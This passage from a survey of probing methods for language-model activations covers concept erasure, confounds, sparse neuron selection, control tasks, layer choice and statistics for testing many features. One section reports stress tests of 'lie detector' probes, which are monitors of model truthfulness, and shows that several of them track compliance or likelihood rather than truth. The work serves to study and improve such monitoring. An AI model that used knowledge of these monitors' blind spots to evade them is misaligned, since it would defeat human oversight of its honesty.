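Counterfactual edits do the reverse, changing the nuisance attribute and keeping the target feature the same. They can be used as a test, as in Klein's study, or as extra training data. If every review appears in two versions with the same service label, one praising the food and one criticising it, the opinion of the food no longer predicts the label.

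It is hard to change the nuisance without changing anything else. One accepted edit in Klein's study added a negation by turning "one-of-a-kind" into "not ordinary", which also weakens the praise. Another experiment used toxic and harmless comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. Klein replaced these groups with Christians or straight people, but both judges accepted only 13% of the swaps. For example, if a sentence says that a baker discriminated against a gay couple, making the couple straight changes the claim. The swaps that pass such a filter are probably the easy cases, so the effect measured on them may not hold for the rest.

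### Erasing the nuisance direction

Erasure leaves the texts alone and changes the activations. In the simplest version, a researcher finds a direction v of length 1 that predicts the nuisance and subtracts each activation vector's component along it:

x′ = x − (v · x)v.

If v comes from a probe, the proof by Kumar and colleagues also applies to that probe. A probe for the nuisance may also give weight to the target, so subtracting the probe's direction removes part of the target. A common method repeats this subtraction until no linear probe can detect the nuisance. In experiments on four datasets, the damage to the target grew with the correlation between the target and the nuisance, until a classifier for the target did no better than chance. Removing the nuisance could also make a classifier that had not used it less accurate, or cause that classifier to start relying on it.

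LEACE, a later method, finds the smallest change that makes the average activation vector the same with and without the nuisance. On the data used for fitting, no linear classifier can then predict the nuisance better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that preventing linear prediction of the nuisance is the wrong goal when the target and the nuisance are correlated.

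The 0.9 table shows why. A clean score, 1 for good service and 0 for bad, averages 0.9 over reviews with good food and 0.1 over the others. LEACE requires these averages to be equal, so it rules out the clean score. The score T − 0.8N meets this requirement because it averages 0.1 in both groups. But its edit effect is −0.8, so the erasure has replaced one dependence on food with another in the opposite direction. The only other ways to make the averages equal are to weaken or remove the information about service, or to separate good from bad service by different amounts in the two groups.

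He and colleagues confirmed this on image models. In hospital X-rays, chest tubes are strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces a method that protects the target's signal during erasure, but by the same proof it has to leave some of the nuisance within the target's classes.

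The better goal is to erase the difference that the nuisance makes among texts with the same target label. He and colleagues adapted LEACE to do this, and Klein's erased probes follow the same principle. In Klein's biographies, this erasure cut the edit effect of a logistic probe in Qwen from 0.22 to 0.07 while barely changing its AUROC. On restaurant reviews, the effect fell from 0.83 to 0.34. Some of the remaining effect may be estimation error, since two of the four cells contain only 100 reviews.

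A linear method also can't remove information that a nonlinear classifier could still find, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes removing such information as a largely open problem. He et al. give an example in which the activation is 1 when exactly one of T and N is present, and 0 otherwise. If T and N are independent and each is present half the time, the activation alone gives no information about N, but the activation and T together determine N exactly.

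### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

Lie detectors are probes that are meant to find out whether a model's answer is true. Models learn during training to answer truthfully and to follow instructions, so true answers also tend to be the likely and obedient ones. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three test sets in which truth conflicts with one of these attributes:

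- **Likelihood (200 answers).** The model sees a quiz whose scoring rule rewards wrong answers, with 16 rounds already played, most of them answered wrongly. For the next question, "Is 11 a prime number?", the false answer is then much more likely than the true one. This held for every question in the set.
- **Persona belief (200 answers).** The instructions ask the model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and add that the answer may agree or disagree with her.
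- **Compliance (400 answers).** The instructions demand an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and a false one as "[11]". Other questions demand round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't give away the label.

In each set, the other attribute always points the wrong way. An AUROC near 0 therefore means that the probe follows that attribute, or something close to it, more than truth. These are results for Llama 3.3 70B, with each probe described by its training data:

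| Training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the instructions | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements, plus forced-opposite questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

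On the compliance test, eight of the nine older probes scored below 0.5, and the ninth had its sign reversed from the start. But the failures vary a lot by model. The probe in the fourth row scored 0.03 on Llama but 0.99 on Gemma 3. A probe's training data alone doesn't determine which nuisance attribute it will pick up, so these tests have to be repeated for every model.

von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe in the table to avoid these confounds. Its forced-opposite questions come with an instruction such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer is "Yes". The training data include both answers, labelled by whether they are true, so in these examples obedience always accompanies falsehood. Adding such questions to the first probe's data was enough to raise its compliance score from 0.11 to 1.00.

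This is strong evidence that the training data caused the failure on Llama. It doesn't show that the new probe ignores compliance, because these are conflict tests, and s₂ also scores 1 on a conflict test. Nuisance-only edits, which put the same true answer in the right and the wrong brackets, would settle whether it does. Von Klinski and colleagues expect many more confounds.

### Grammaticality against probability

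Language models learn to predict text, so it is natural to suspect that a probe for grammaticality really detects how probable a sentence is. Hu and colleagues write the probability of a string s as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m),

summed over the messages m that someone might want to express and over whether they do so grammatically (g). A string can be improbable because it contains an error or because its message is unusual. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical, but a model might reasonably give a higher probability to "He went to the store herself", since stories about a "he" are far more common than stories about a Cordelia. For the same reason, no single probability threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones well.

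In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes on ordinary sentences and on damaged copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They then tested the probes on *BLiMP*, CoLA and a third grammar benchmark. The probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did. When both sentences in a pair were grammatical but only one was plausible, probability did substantially better than the probes. This is good evidence that the probes measured something other than probability, because a probe that merely measured probability should have done about as well as probability on both tests.

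Wang, Qiu and colleagues also report rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.47 between probe scores and probabilities. These are harder to interpret because grammaticality affects both quantities, so even a probe that responded only to grammaticality would show some correlation. Klein's leakage measure avoids this problem by testing whether the probe gives higher scores to more probable sentences among equally grammatical ones.

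The probes have access to information about probability, since a linear model could predict a sentence's average log-probability from the activations at its last token, explaining 51% to 68% of the variance. The training data may also lead the probes to rely on this information, because inserting random words makes a sentence less probable as well as ungrammatical.

Li and Kim tested their grammaticality probes on 26 datasets that contrast other properties, such as plausibility, truth and how easily a reader can picture the sentence. They concluded that these properties can't fully explain the separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A more direct test would be to select pairs in which the model assigns the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability, like the two about the store, and report the probe's accuracy on those pairs separately.

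### Confound or part of the concept

All these methods assume that someone has decided which attributes don't belong to the feature. *Probing the Probes* calls an attribute spurious if it predicts a concept but isn't causally necessary for it, and tests how much such attributes contribute. The experiment took images that a probe had wrongly classified as containing a concept, such as a horse, and trained a second probe to detect them instead. No horses were labelled as horses in the second probe's training data. Even so, these second probes detected the original concepts with 74% accuracy on average over 148 concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

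An attribute is a confound if the correct label would stay the same when only that attribute changed. Changing the gender in a surgeon's biography doesn't change the person's occupation, so gender is a confound. Changing an insult into a compliment usually makes a comment harmless, so the insult is part of the concept of toxicity. This is a better test than whether the concept requires the attribute. Toxicity doesn't require an insult, because a threat is also toxic, but a toxicity probe should not ignore insults.

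For some attributes, it is unclear whether they are part of the feature or only accompany it. When Klein swapped the groups in comments about Muslims and LGBTQ people, one judge thought the toxicity stayed the same in 45% of cases and the other in 100%. This kind of disagreement is about what toxicity means, so no erasure method can resolve it. The researcher has to state a definition and have people apply it to a sample of edited texts. If they often disagree, it is better to report results separately for texts with and without the attribute than to remove the attribute.

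Grammatical category is similarly hard to separate from word identity. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that many words belong almost exclusively to one category, so a probe for nouns may have learned a list of nouns. A list is enough for tagging most words, but supporting the claim that the model represents the category itself requires testing the probe on words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, or on nouns it never saw in training.

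The same attribute can be the feature for one probe and a nuisance for another, depending on the probe's purpose. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the answer the model gives in its default role as an assistant, so Nora's belief is a nuisance. Someone studying how models represent fictional characters would want a probe for Nora's belief, and the true value of 7 × 6 would be the nuisance.

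A model may also combine two attributes that people treat as separate. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), the direction for whether an argument is logically valid had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 with the direction for whether a statement is plausible. For other concepts, the similarity was between −0.17 and 0.13. If this overlap is a property of the model, balancing the examples won't remove it, and a probe for validity may keep responding to plausibility, as the service probes did to food. In that case the overlap is a finding about the model, and a survey that reported only the score after plausibility was erased would leave it out.

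## Choosing the probe, the layer and the controls

A probe's score depends on the classifier and the layer as well as on the model. A weak classifier can miss a feature that the activations contain, and a strong one can compute the feature from other information. Picking the best of many layers also raises the score, even if none of them contains the feature.

### Four kinds of probe

| Probe | Assumption | Cost | If it succeeds | If it fails |
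|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference | The class averages differ along a useful direction | One pass over the data | A very simple rule predicts the feature | Correlated noise may hide a linear feature |
| Logistic | A flat boundary separates the classes | Optimisation, choice of penalty | Some direction predicts the feature | The feature may be nonlinear, or the examples too few |
| k-sparse | k neurons or latents are enough | Selection, then a logistic fit | A few neurons predict the feature | The feature may be spread out, or the selection poor |
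| Nonlinear | A small network can separate the classes | More examples and tuning | The activations contain enough to work out the feature | Absence is more likely, but not certain |

The mean-difference probe is the mass-mean probe that Li and Kim used for grammaticality. It has no weights to optimise, so it works well with few examples, but it ignores correlations between activation entries. Suppose one entry equals the feature plus noise, and a second entry contains only the same noise. The second entry has the same average in both classes, so the mean-difference probe gives it no weight and the noise stays in the score. A logistic probe can subtract the second entry from the first and recover the feature exactly. It then gives the second entry a large weight even though that entry contains no information about the feature by itself, so a large weight is weak evidence that a neuron represents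 a feature.

Nonlinear probes are harder to interpret because they can do some of the computation themselves. If one direction encodes whether a verb is plural and another whether it is past tense, a small network can combine them to detect verbs that are plural or past tense but not both, although the model may never have computed that feature. Gurnee and colleagues give the extreme example of a hypothetical probe made by training GPT-3 on token embeddings, which could surely find any feature, whether or not the model under study represents it.

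A logistic probe with a penalty on large weights is a sensible default, with a mean-difference probe as a check. If both fail, a nonlinear probe is worth training. If it succeeds, the feature may be nonlinear, or the labels may not match how the model represents the feature, as in the Othello case.

### Finding the best k neurons

Each layer of the largest model in the 2023 survey has 16,384 neurons, which make 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples. Nobody can train a probe on each, so k-sparse probing needs a shortcut. Gurnee and colleagues describe several. The fastest uses the mean difference:

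1. For each neuron j, calculate sⱼ, its average activation on the positives minus its average on the negatives.
2. Keep the k neurons with the largest absolute values of sⱼ.
3. Train a logistic probe on those neurons alone.

Adaptive thresholding lets the neurons compete within a probe:

1. Start with a large set, such as the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences.
2. Train a logistic probe on them, with penalties on both the absolute and the squared weights.
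3. Keep the neurons with the largest absolute weights and drop the rest.
4. Retrain on the survivors, and repeat until k neurons remain.

Optimal sparse probing looks for the provably best set:

1. Keep the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences.
2. Define a linear classifier in which at most k weights may differ from zero.
3. Run a solver that keeps raising a lower bound on the loss any such classifier could have. It stops when its best classifier meets the bound, or after 60 seconds.

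The guarantee covers only those 50 neurons and the loss on the training data. In the example with shared noise, the first step would have discarded the second neuron. The solver also often ran out of time, especially for larger k.

The table gives the average F1 over models and features, using the best layer for each:

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
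| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of a logistic probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The mean difference works about as well as any other method for a single neuron and only slightly worse for eight. Gurnee and colleagues recommend it when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for testing many values of k (the number of neurons), and optimal sparse probing when a study needs a formal guarantee.

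They also train the same kind of logistic probe on the chosen neurons, regardless of how the neurons were selected. This avoids a problem that *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identified in earlier work. Researchers often ranked neurons with a probe and then judged the ranking with that same probe, so a good score could come from a good classifier rather than a good ranking.

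The row for random neurons matters most for interpretation, because eight random neurons reach an F1 of 0.755, which makes 0.89 at k = 8 much less impressive. The advantage of selecting neurons by mean difference falls from 0.26 at k = 1 to 0.14 at k = 8. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a study of factual errors, ran a stricter version of this comparison. For each set size from 4 to 256 neurons, it drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model at every size, but the gap shrank as the sets grew, and a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal.

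The smallest k that works also depends on the probe's inputs. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic. Even for these simple concepts, the performance of probes on SAE latents generally levelled off only at about ten latents.

### Why sparse selection is unstable

Sparse probes often lead to claims about particular neurons. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons reliably predict hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. This could mean that a small set of neurons is enough for prediction, or that these particular neurons are special. The second claim needs much more evidence, because many other sets might predict equally well.

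The usual selection method adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. If two neurons have identical activations, only the sum of their weights affects the probe's predictions. When that sum has to be 1, the L1 penalty is 1 whether the weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). Real neurons are never quite identical, and the one that fits the training sample slightly better tends to get all the weight, so a different sample can reverse the choice. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is 1 for (1, 0) but 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

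Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested whether this affects hallucination neurons. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it always or never answered correctly. They then used an L1 probe to select neurons from all 348,160 in the model. They checked whether each selected neuron had a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one, whether resampling the training data changed the selection, and whether an L2 probe ranked the same neurons highest. They measured the overlap between resamples as the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in either.

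| Dataset | AUROC | Neurons selected | With a correlated partner | Overlap between resamples | Also top-ranked by L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.82 | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.97 | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 0.63 | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a correlated partner. An overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten share only six or seven neurons. The selections for BioASQ and NQ-Open had no neurons in common, yet a probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ. The signal therefore extends well beyond the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues conclude that detection is robust but that the signal can't be localised to a unique set of neurons.

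Their evidence is limited to two closely related models and five resamples, and they describe their thresholds as rough guidelines. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance, so a partner may not be a full substitute. One would also expect low agreement with the L2 ranking even if the signal is strong. With 20 near-copies of a neuron, an L2 probe gives each about a twentieth of the weight, which can rank them all below a weaker neuron that has no copies. A more direct test would be to delete the selected neurons, select again from the rest, and see how far the score falls.

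In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained L1 probes to detect AI-written text from 9,216 activations in BERT, using 7,500 texts for each of six text generators. Selection was fairly stable, with an average overlap of 0.67 to 0.76 between the neurons selected in 15 fits per generator. They called a neuron stable if at least 80% of the fits selected it, which left 45 to 62 neurons, and probes on these alone were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate. But when they replaced the selected neurons' activations with their averages, a probe on all the activations kept most of its accuracy, so even a stable selection can be one of many that would work.

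The overlap figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Blicharz and Grunwald chose the penalty and the number of texts to make selection as stable as possible. Any two of their training sets also shared about 75% to 80% of their texts, whereas two resamples of the kind Cavus and colleagues used share about 63%. The 80% rule is still a good one for surveys that name neurons, and it helps to report the overlap between fits and the score of a probe without the named neurons as well.

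### The dispute over probe capacity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that activations encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task. If activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. These tags have no linguistic basis, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Then

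selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers above its word vectors. These are results for the first layer, with 45 possible tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
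| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and over 21 points more accurate on the random ones. Its extra accuracy may therefore come from its capacity to memorise, though even the linear probe memorises a lot. Dropout, which limits a network by randomly switching off units during training, didn't help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

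Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should simply use the best probe they can find. Let T be the tag and R the activations. The information that R contains about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can calculate the second term directly, but a probe's average loss, H_q(T | R), can never be below it. Therefore

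I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A better probe lowers the loss and brings the estimate closer to the truth. On this view, learning the task is the same as finding the information. Its proponents also object to penalising memorisation, because knowing a language partly means memorising words.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under their definition, a perfect probe would find as much information in the activations as in the original text, provided every sentence produces different activations. Processing a sentence can't add information about it, and if the activations always differ, none is lost. The probe's score would therefore describe the language and not the model. They conclude that future work should define how easily a probe can extract information, but they don't attempt this.

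Their experiments compared BERT with fixed word vectors in 11 languages, training 50 deep probes for each comparison and keeping the best. In English, the tags have 3.61 bits of uncertainty, which falls to 0.39 with word vectors and 0.23 with BERT, so most of the information about the tags is in the word itself. In Turkish, BERT scored 0.13 bits worse than the word vectors. The true value for BERT can't be worse, because its activations also identify the word. With limited data, even the best of 50 probes partly measures how easy the information is to extract.

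### Measuring effort with description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes this effort. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the "online" version:

1. Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels without a probe. With K classes, this costs t₁ log₂ K bits.
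2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all labels have arrived.

The total is the code length. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. With one set of activations, the probe needs 0.2 bits per label after the first block, for a total of 100 + 900 × 0.2 = 280 bits. With another set, it needs 0.9, 0.6 and finally 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 100 + 90 + 120 + 120 = 430 bits. Both probes reach 0.2 bits per label, but the second needs more examples to get there.

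Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment using a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

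On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but encoding the random tags takes far more bits. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. The ranking of the first and second layers by accuracy changed with the random seed.

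The two measures disagree about which layer is better. Selectivity in this table is 5.6 for the first layer and 7.9 for the second, but the first has the better code length. Hewitt and Liang found a similar result with linear probes, whose selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 between the layers while accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.6%. They suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so probes there rely less on word identity. Selectivity can therefore rise just because the random task got harder, without any improvement on the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which uses a prompt in place of a classifier, had the same problem. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective and contradicted other evidence in the paper. The paper therefore questions the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe.

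Hewitt and Liang are right that high accuracy from a large probe is weak evidence of how a model stores a feature, but Pimentel and colleagues are also right that a small probe's failure can't show that the information is missing. These points mostly concern different questions. To find out whether activations contain a feature at all, a researcher should try a range of probes and report the best result. A linear probe's score and code length are more informative about whether the feature is readily available. Selectivity is useful for comparing probes on the same activations but less reliable for comparing layers. According to Belinkov, Zhu and Rudzicz later found that selectivity and the alternative from Pimentel and colleagues are almost equivalent in theory and in practice. A linear probe has more weights when the model is wider, so capacity can differ between models even when the type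 of probe is the same.

### Selectivity in a survey of 58 features

*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) used selectivity to locate 58 psycholinguistic features in ten models with 304 million to 32 billion parameters. The features are properties of words, such as how common or concrete they are, how pleasant their meaning is, and how quickly people recognise them. Most of the values come from human ratings or experiments.

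They presented each word alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", or in 50 natural sentences whose activations they averaged. For every feature, model and layer, they drew 4,000 words and fitted ridge regression, a linear probe for quantities with an L2 penalty. They scored it by R² on held-out words, where 1 is perfect, 0 is as good as guessing the average, and negative values are worse than that. Five-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times, gave 50 estimates for each combination. They then shuffled the feature's values among the words and did it all again:

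selectivity = R² with real values − R² with shuffled values.

The shuffled R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so selectivity was always higher than the raw R². For example, a probe with an R² of 0.50 on the real values and −0.20 on the shuffled ones has a selectivity of 0.70.

Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control task, a probe can't benefit here from memorising the shuffled values, because each word has a single vector and the test words are new. In their task, the same word occurs in the training and test data, so memorising its tag helps. The negative R² measures how much the probe overfits noise. Subtracting it raises the scores of layers where the probe overfits more, which isn't obviously desirable.

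The advice to avoid late layers is well supported for decoders, which generate text from left to right, but less certain for encoders such as BERT, which read text in both directions. Selectivity was never highest at the final layer. In decoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in under 1% of cases, by either selectivity or raw R². In encoders, this happened in 7% of cases by selectivity but 30% by raw R².

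Other findings hold for both measures. Showing words in context raised the median selectivity by 0.112 and the median R² by 0.106, and it helped for all 58 features. Selectivity tended to peak in earlier layers for word frequency than for concreteness or pleasantness, and the order of the features was similar across models. A survey that uses this control should also report the raw scores.

### Controls beyond single words

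Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to sentences. One approach is to identify groups of examples that a probe might recognise and build the control around those groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds its control around positions in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying an activation vector from the reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting the position.

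The first control gives all vectors from the same position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can recognise positions. The second shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between vectors and labels. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In a survey of many features, examples could be grouped by person's name, template or document source instead of position. Shuffling labels across the whole dataset, as Li and Kim did, is still useful for showing how high a score can get by chance.

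Comparing neurons with random directions tests whether individual neurons are meaningful. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations for their two-word phrases by a random matrix, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the neurons. In early layers of Pythia-1B, the 50 best neurons predicted phrases better than the 50 best mixtures. If the neurons had been an arbitrary set of coordinates, both sets should have done about equally well.

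An untrained model shows how much of a score comes from the architecture. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random ones. These are accuracies at the first layer:

| Task | Word vectors only | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Grammatical dependency | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
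| Relation between two nouns | 55.8% | 69.1% | 75.2% |

For dependencies, the trained layer scores 13.1 points above the word vectors, but the random layer accounts for 9.4 of those points because it still mixes in information from neighbouring words, which the probe can use. For phrase types, the random layer accounts for only 1.7 of 10.5 points, so the trained layer's score is much better evidence of something the model learned. Code length separates the trained and random models more clearly, with dependencies taking 74 kilobits with the trained layer and 106 with the random one.

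A model with trained word vectors but otherwise random weights is a stricter baseline than a fully random model, and a survey should specify which one it uses. Word vectors alone, or a transformer's input embeddings, are a weaker baseline because they contain no information about context.

### Which layer, and where within it

Many studies probe the final layer by default, but it is often not the best choice. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran over 144,000 probe evaluations on image and language models. The language experiments cover nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. They probed eight points within each layer, averaging the activations over all tokens in a text.

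The best point was usually the second normalisation step at a middle depth. This is the residual stream after attention has added its output, rescaled before it enters the MLP. These are the average gains in accuracy over the final layer's residual stream:

| Where to probe | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at 60% depth | 0.5 points |
| Second normalisation step at 60% depth | 2.4 points |
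| Best layer and point for each model | 2.9 points |

On average, the fixed choice in the second row recovered 86% of the largest possible gain. Choosing the best residual-stream layer for each model recovered only 39%.

The 86% is probably somewhat optimistic. Odonnat and colleagues call the largest gain an "oracle" because finding it requires the test scores. They also chose the normalisation step and the 60% depth after seeing which locations did best on the same models and tasks. The improvement appears in 21 of 24 tasks, but only new models and tasks would provide an independent test. Part of the advantage may also come from rescaling, since penalised logistic regression is sensitive to the scale of its inputs. Standardising the residual stream before probing would show how much.

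For a survey with little computing time, the normalisation step at 60% depth is a reasonable starting point. With more time, probing every layer is better because features peak at different depths, but the results then need to be corrected for the search across layers.

### The cost of picking the best layer

Suppose a test set has 50 positives and 50 negatives, and the activations contain nothing about the feature. The AUROC is then 0.5 on average, but it varies by chance. With m positives and n negatives, its standard deviation is

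√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)] = √(101 / 30,000) ≈ 0.058.

The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If a model has 32 layers and their scores are independent, the best layer will therefore have an average AUROC of

0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058 ≈ 0.62.

There is a 75% chance that at least one layer scores above 0.60. Searching eight points in each layer raises the average maximum score to about 0.66.

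Scores from real layers aren't independent, because each layer adds to the same residual stream and probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes. If the 32 scores varied like eight independent ones, the highest would average about 0.58. Nobody knows the equivalent number of independent scores in advance, so subtracting a standard correction from the best score isn't reliable.

The remedy is to split the data into three parts. The researcher trains a probe for every layer on the first part, uses the second (the validation data) to choose a layer, and scores only that layer's probe on the third. If no layer contains the feature, the expected score is again 0.5, however many layers the researcher tried. The researcher can also use the validation data to choose the type of probe, the penalty and k.

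Splitting only 100 examples into three parts would leave each part very small. Nested cross-validation uses the data more efficiently because each fold serves as the test set once, and the choice of layer depends only on the other folds. Another option is to shuffle the labels a few hundred times and repeat the entire search each time, including the choice of the best layer. If the best real score is 0.66 and 5% of the shuffled searches do at least as well, the result is only borderline evidence. This method accounts for correlations between layers because the shuffled searches use the same activations.

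Selecting neurons involves an even larger search. Among 10,000 useless neurons, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on 50 positives and 50 negatives. Scores for individual neurons therefore mean little unless they come from examples that weren't used to select the neurons.

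## Scoring many features and ranking interpretability tools

A survey produces at least one score for every feature. Researchers have to combine those scores to compare two models or tools overall, and the ranking can depend on how they combine them.

The most common method is to average scores over features or over categories, though the treebank example showed that these two averages can favour different models. An average also lets a few large differences outweigh many small ones. A win rate, the share of datasets on which one tool beats another, ignores the size of each win. Suppose tool A beats tool B by 0.002 on 80 of 113 datasets and loses by 0.05 on the other 33. A has a win rate of 71%, but its average score is 0.013 lower. Win rates also depend on how the researcher counts ties. If a win means beating every other tool, they depend on the number of tools too, since ten equally good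 tools would each win about 10% of the time.

Another option is to count the features a tool has found, for example by counting those with an AUROC above 0.8. A rise from 0.79 to 0.81 then counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 1. A fixed cutoff also doesn't account for the baseline, so a feature may count as found even when word counts alone predict it with an AUROC of 0.85. Li and Kim's criterion for grammaticality was better because it compared each probe with a shuffled-label control.

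A good report gives the win rate, the average difference with its uncertainty, and the score for every feature, so that readers can combine the scores differently.

### How many datasets a comparison needs

Both tools should run on the same datasets, because a hard dataset lowers both scores and the difference between them varies much less than the scores do. If the difference has a standard deviation of s across N independent datasets, the standard error of its average is s/√N. For s = 0.05:

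| Independent datasets | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.022 | ±0.062 |
| 35 | 0.008 | ±0.017 |
| 113 | 0.005 | ±0.009 |

With five datasets, an average lead of 0.03 is compatible with no real difference. With 113, it is strong evidence.

Real datasets are rarely independent. Two earlier papers supplied 53 of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. If the differences between tools correlate at 0.3 among the datasets from each of those papers, then by the formula for dependent features the 113 datasets are equivalent to about 24 independent ones, and the standard error doubles to 0.010.

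### Testing many features at once

Suppose a survey tests 157 features and counts each one as found if its p-value is below 0.05. If the activations contained none of them, about eight would pass by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among all the findings:

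1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th one with 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the largest i that passes, and count that feature and all those before it as found.

If five features have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, four pass at the 0.05 level without correction. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, so only one passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds, from the smallest p-value to the largest, are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three pass.

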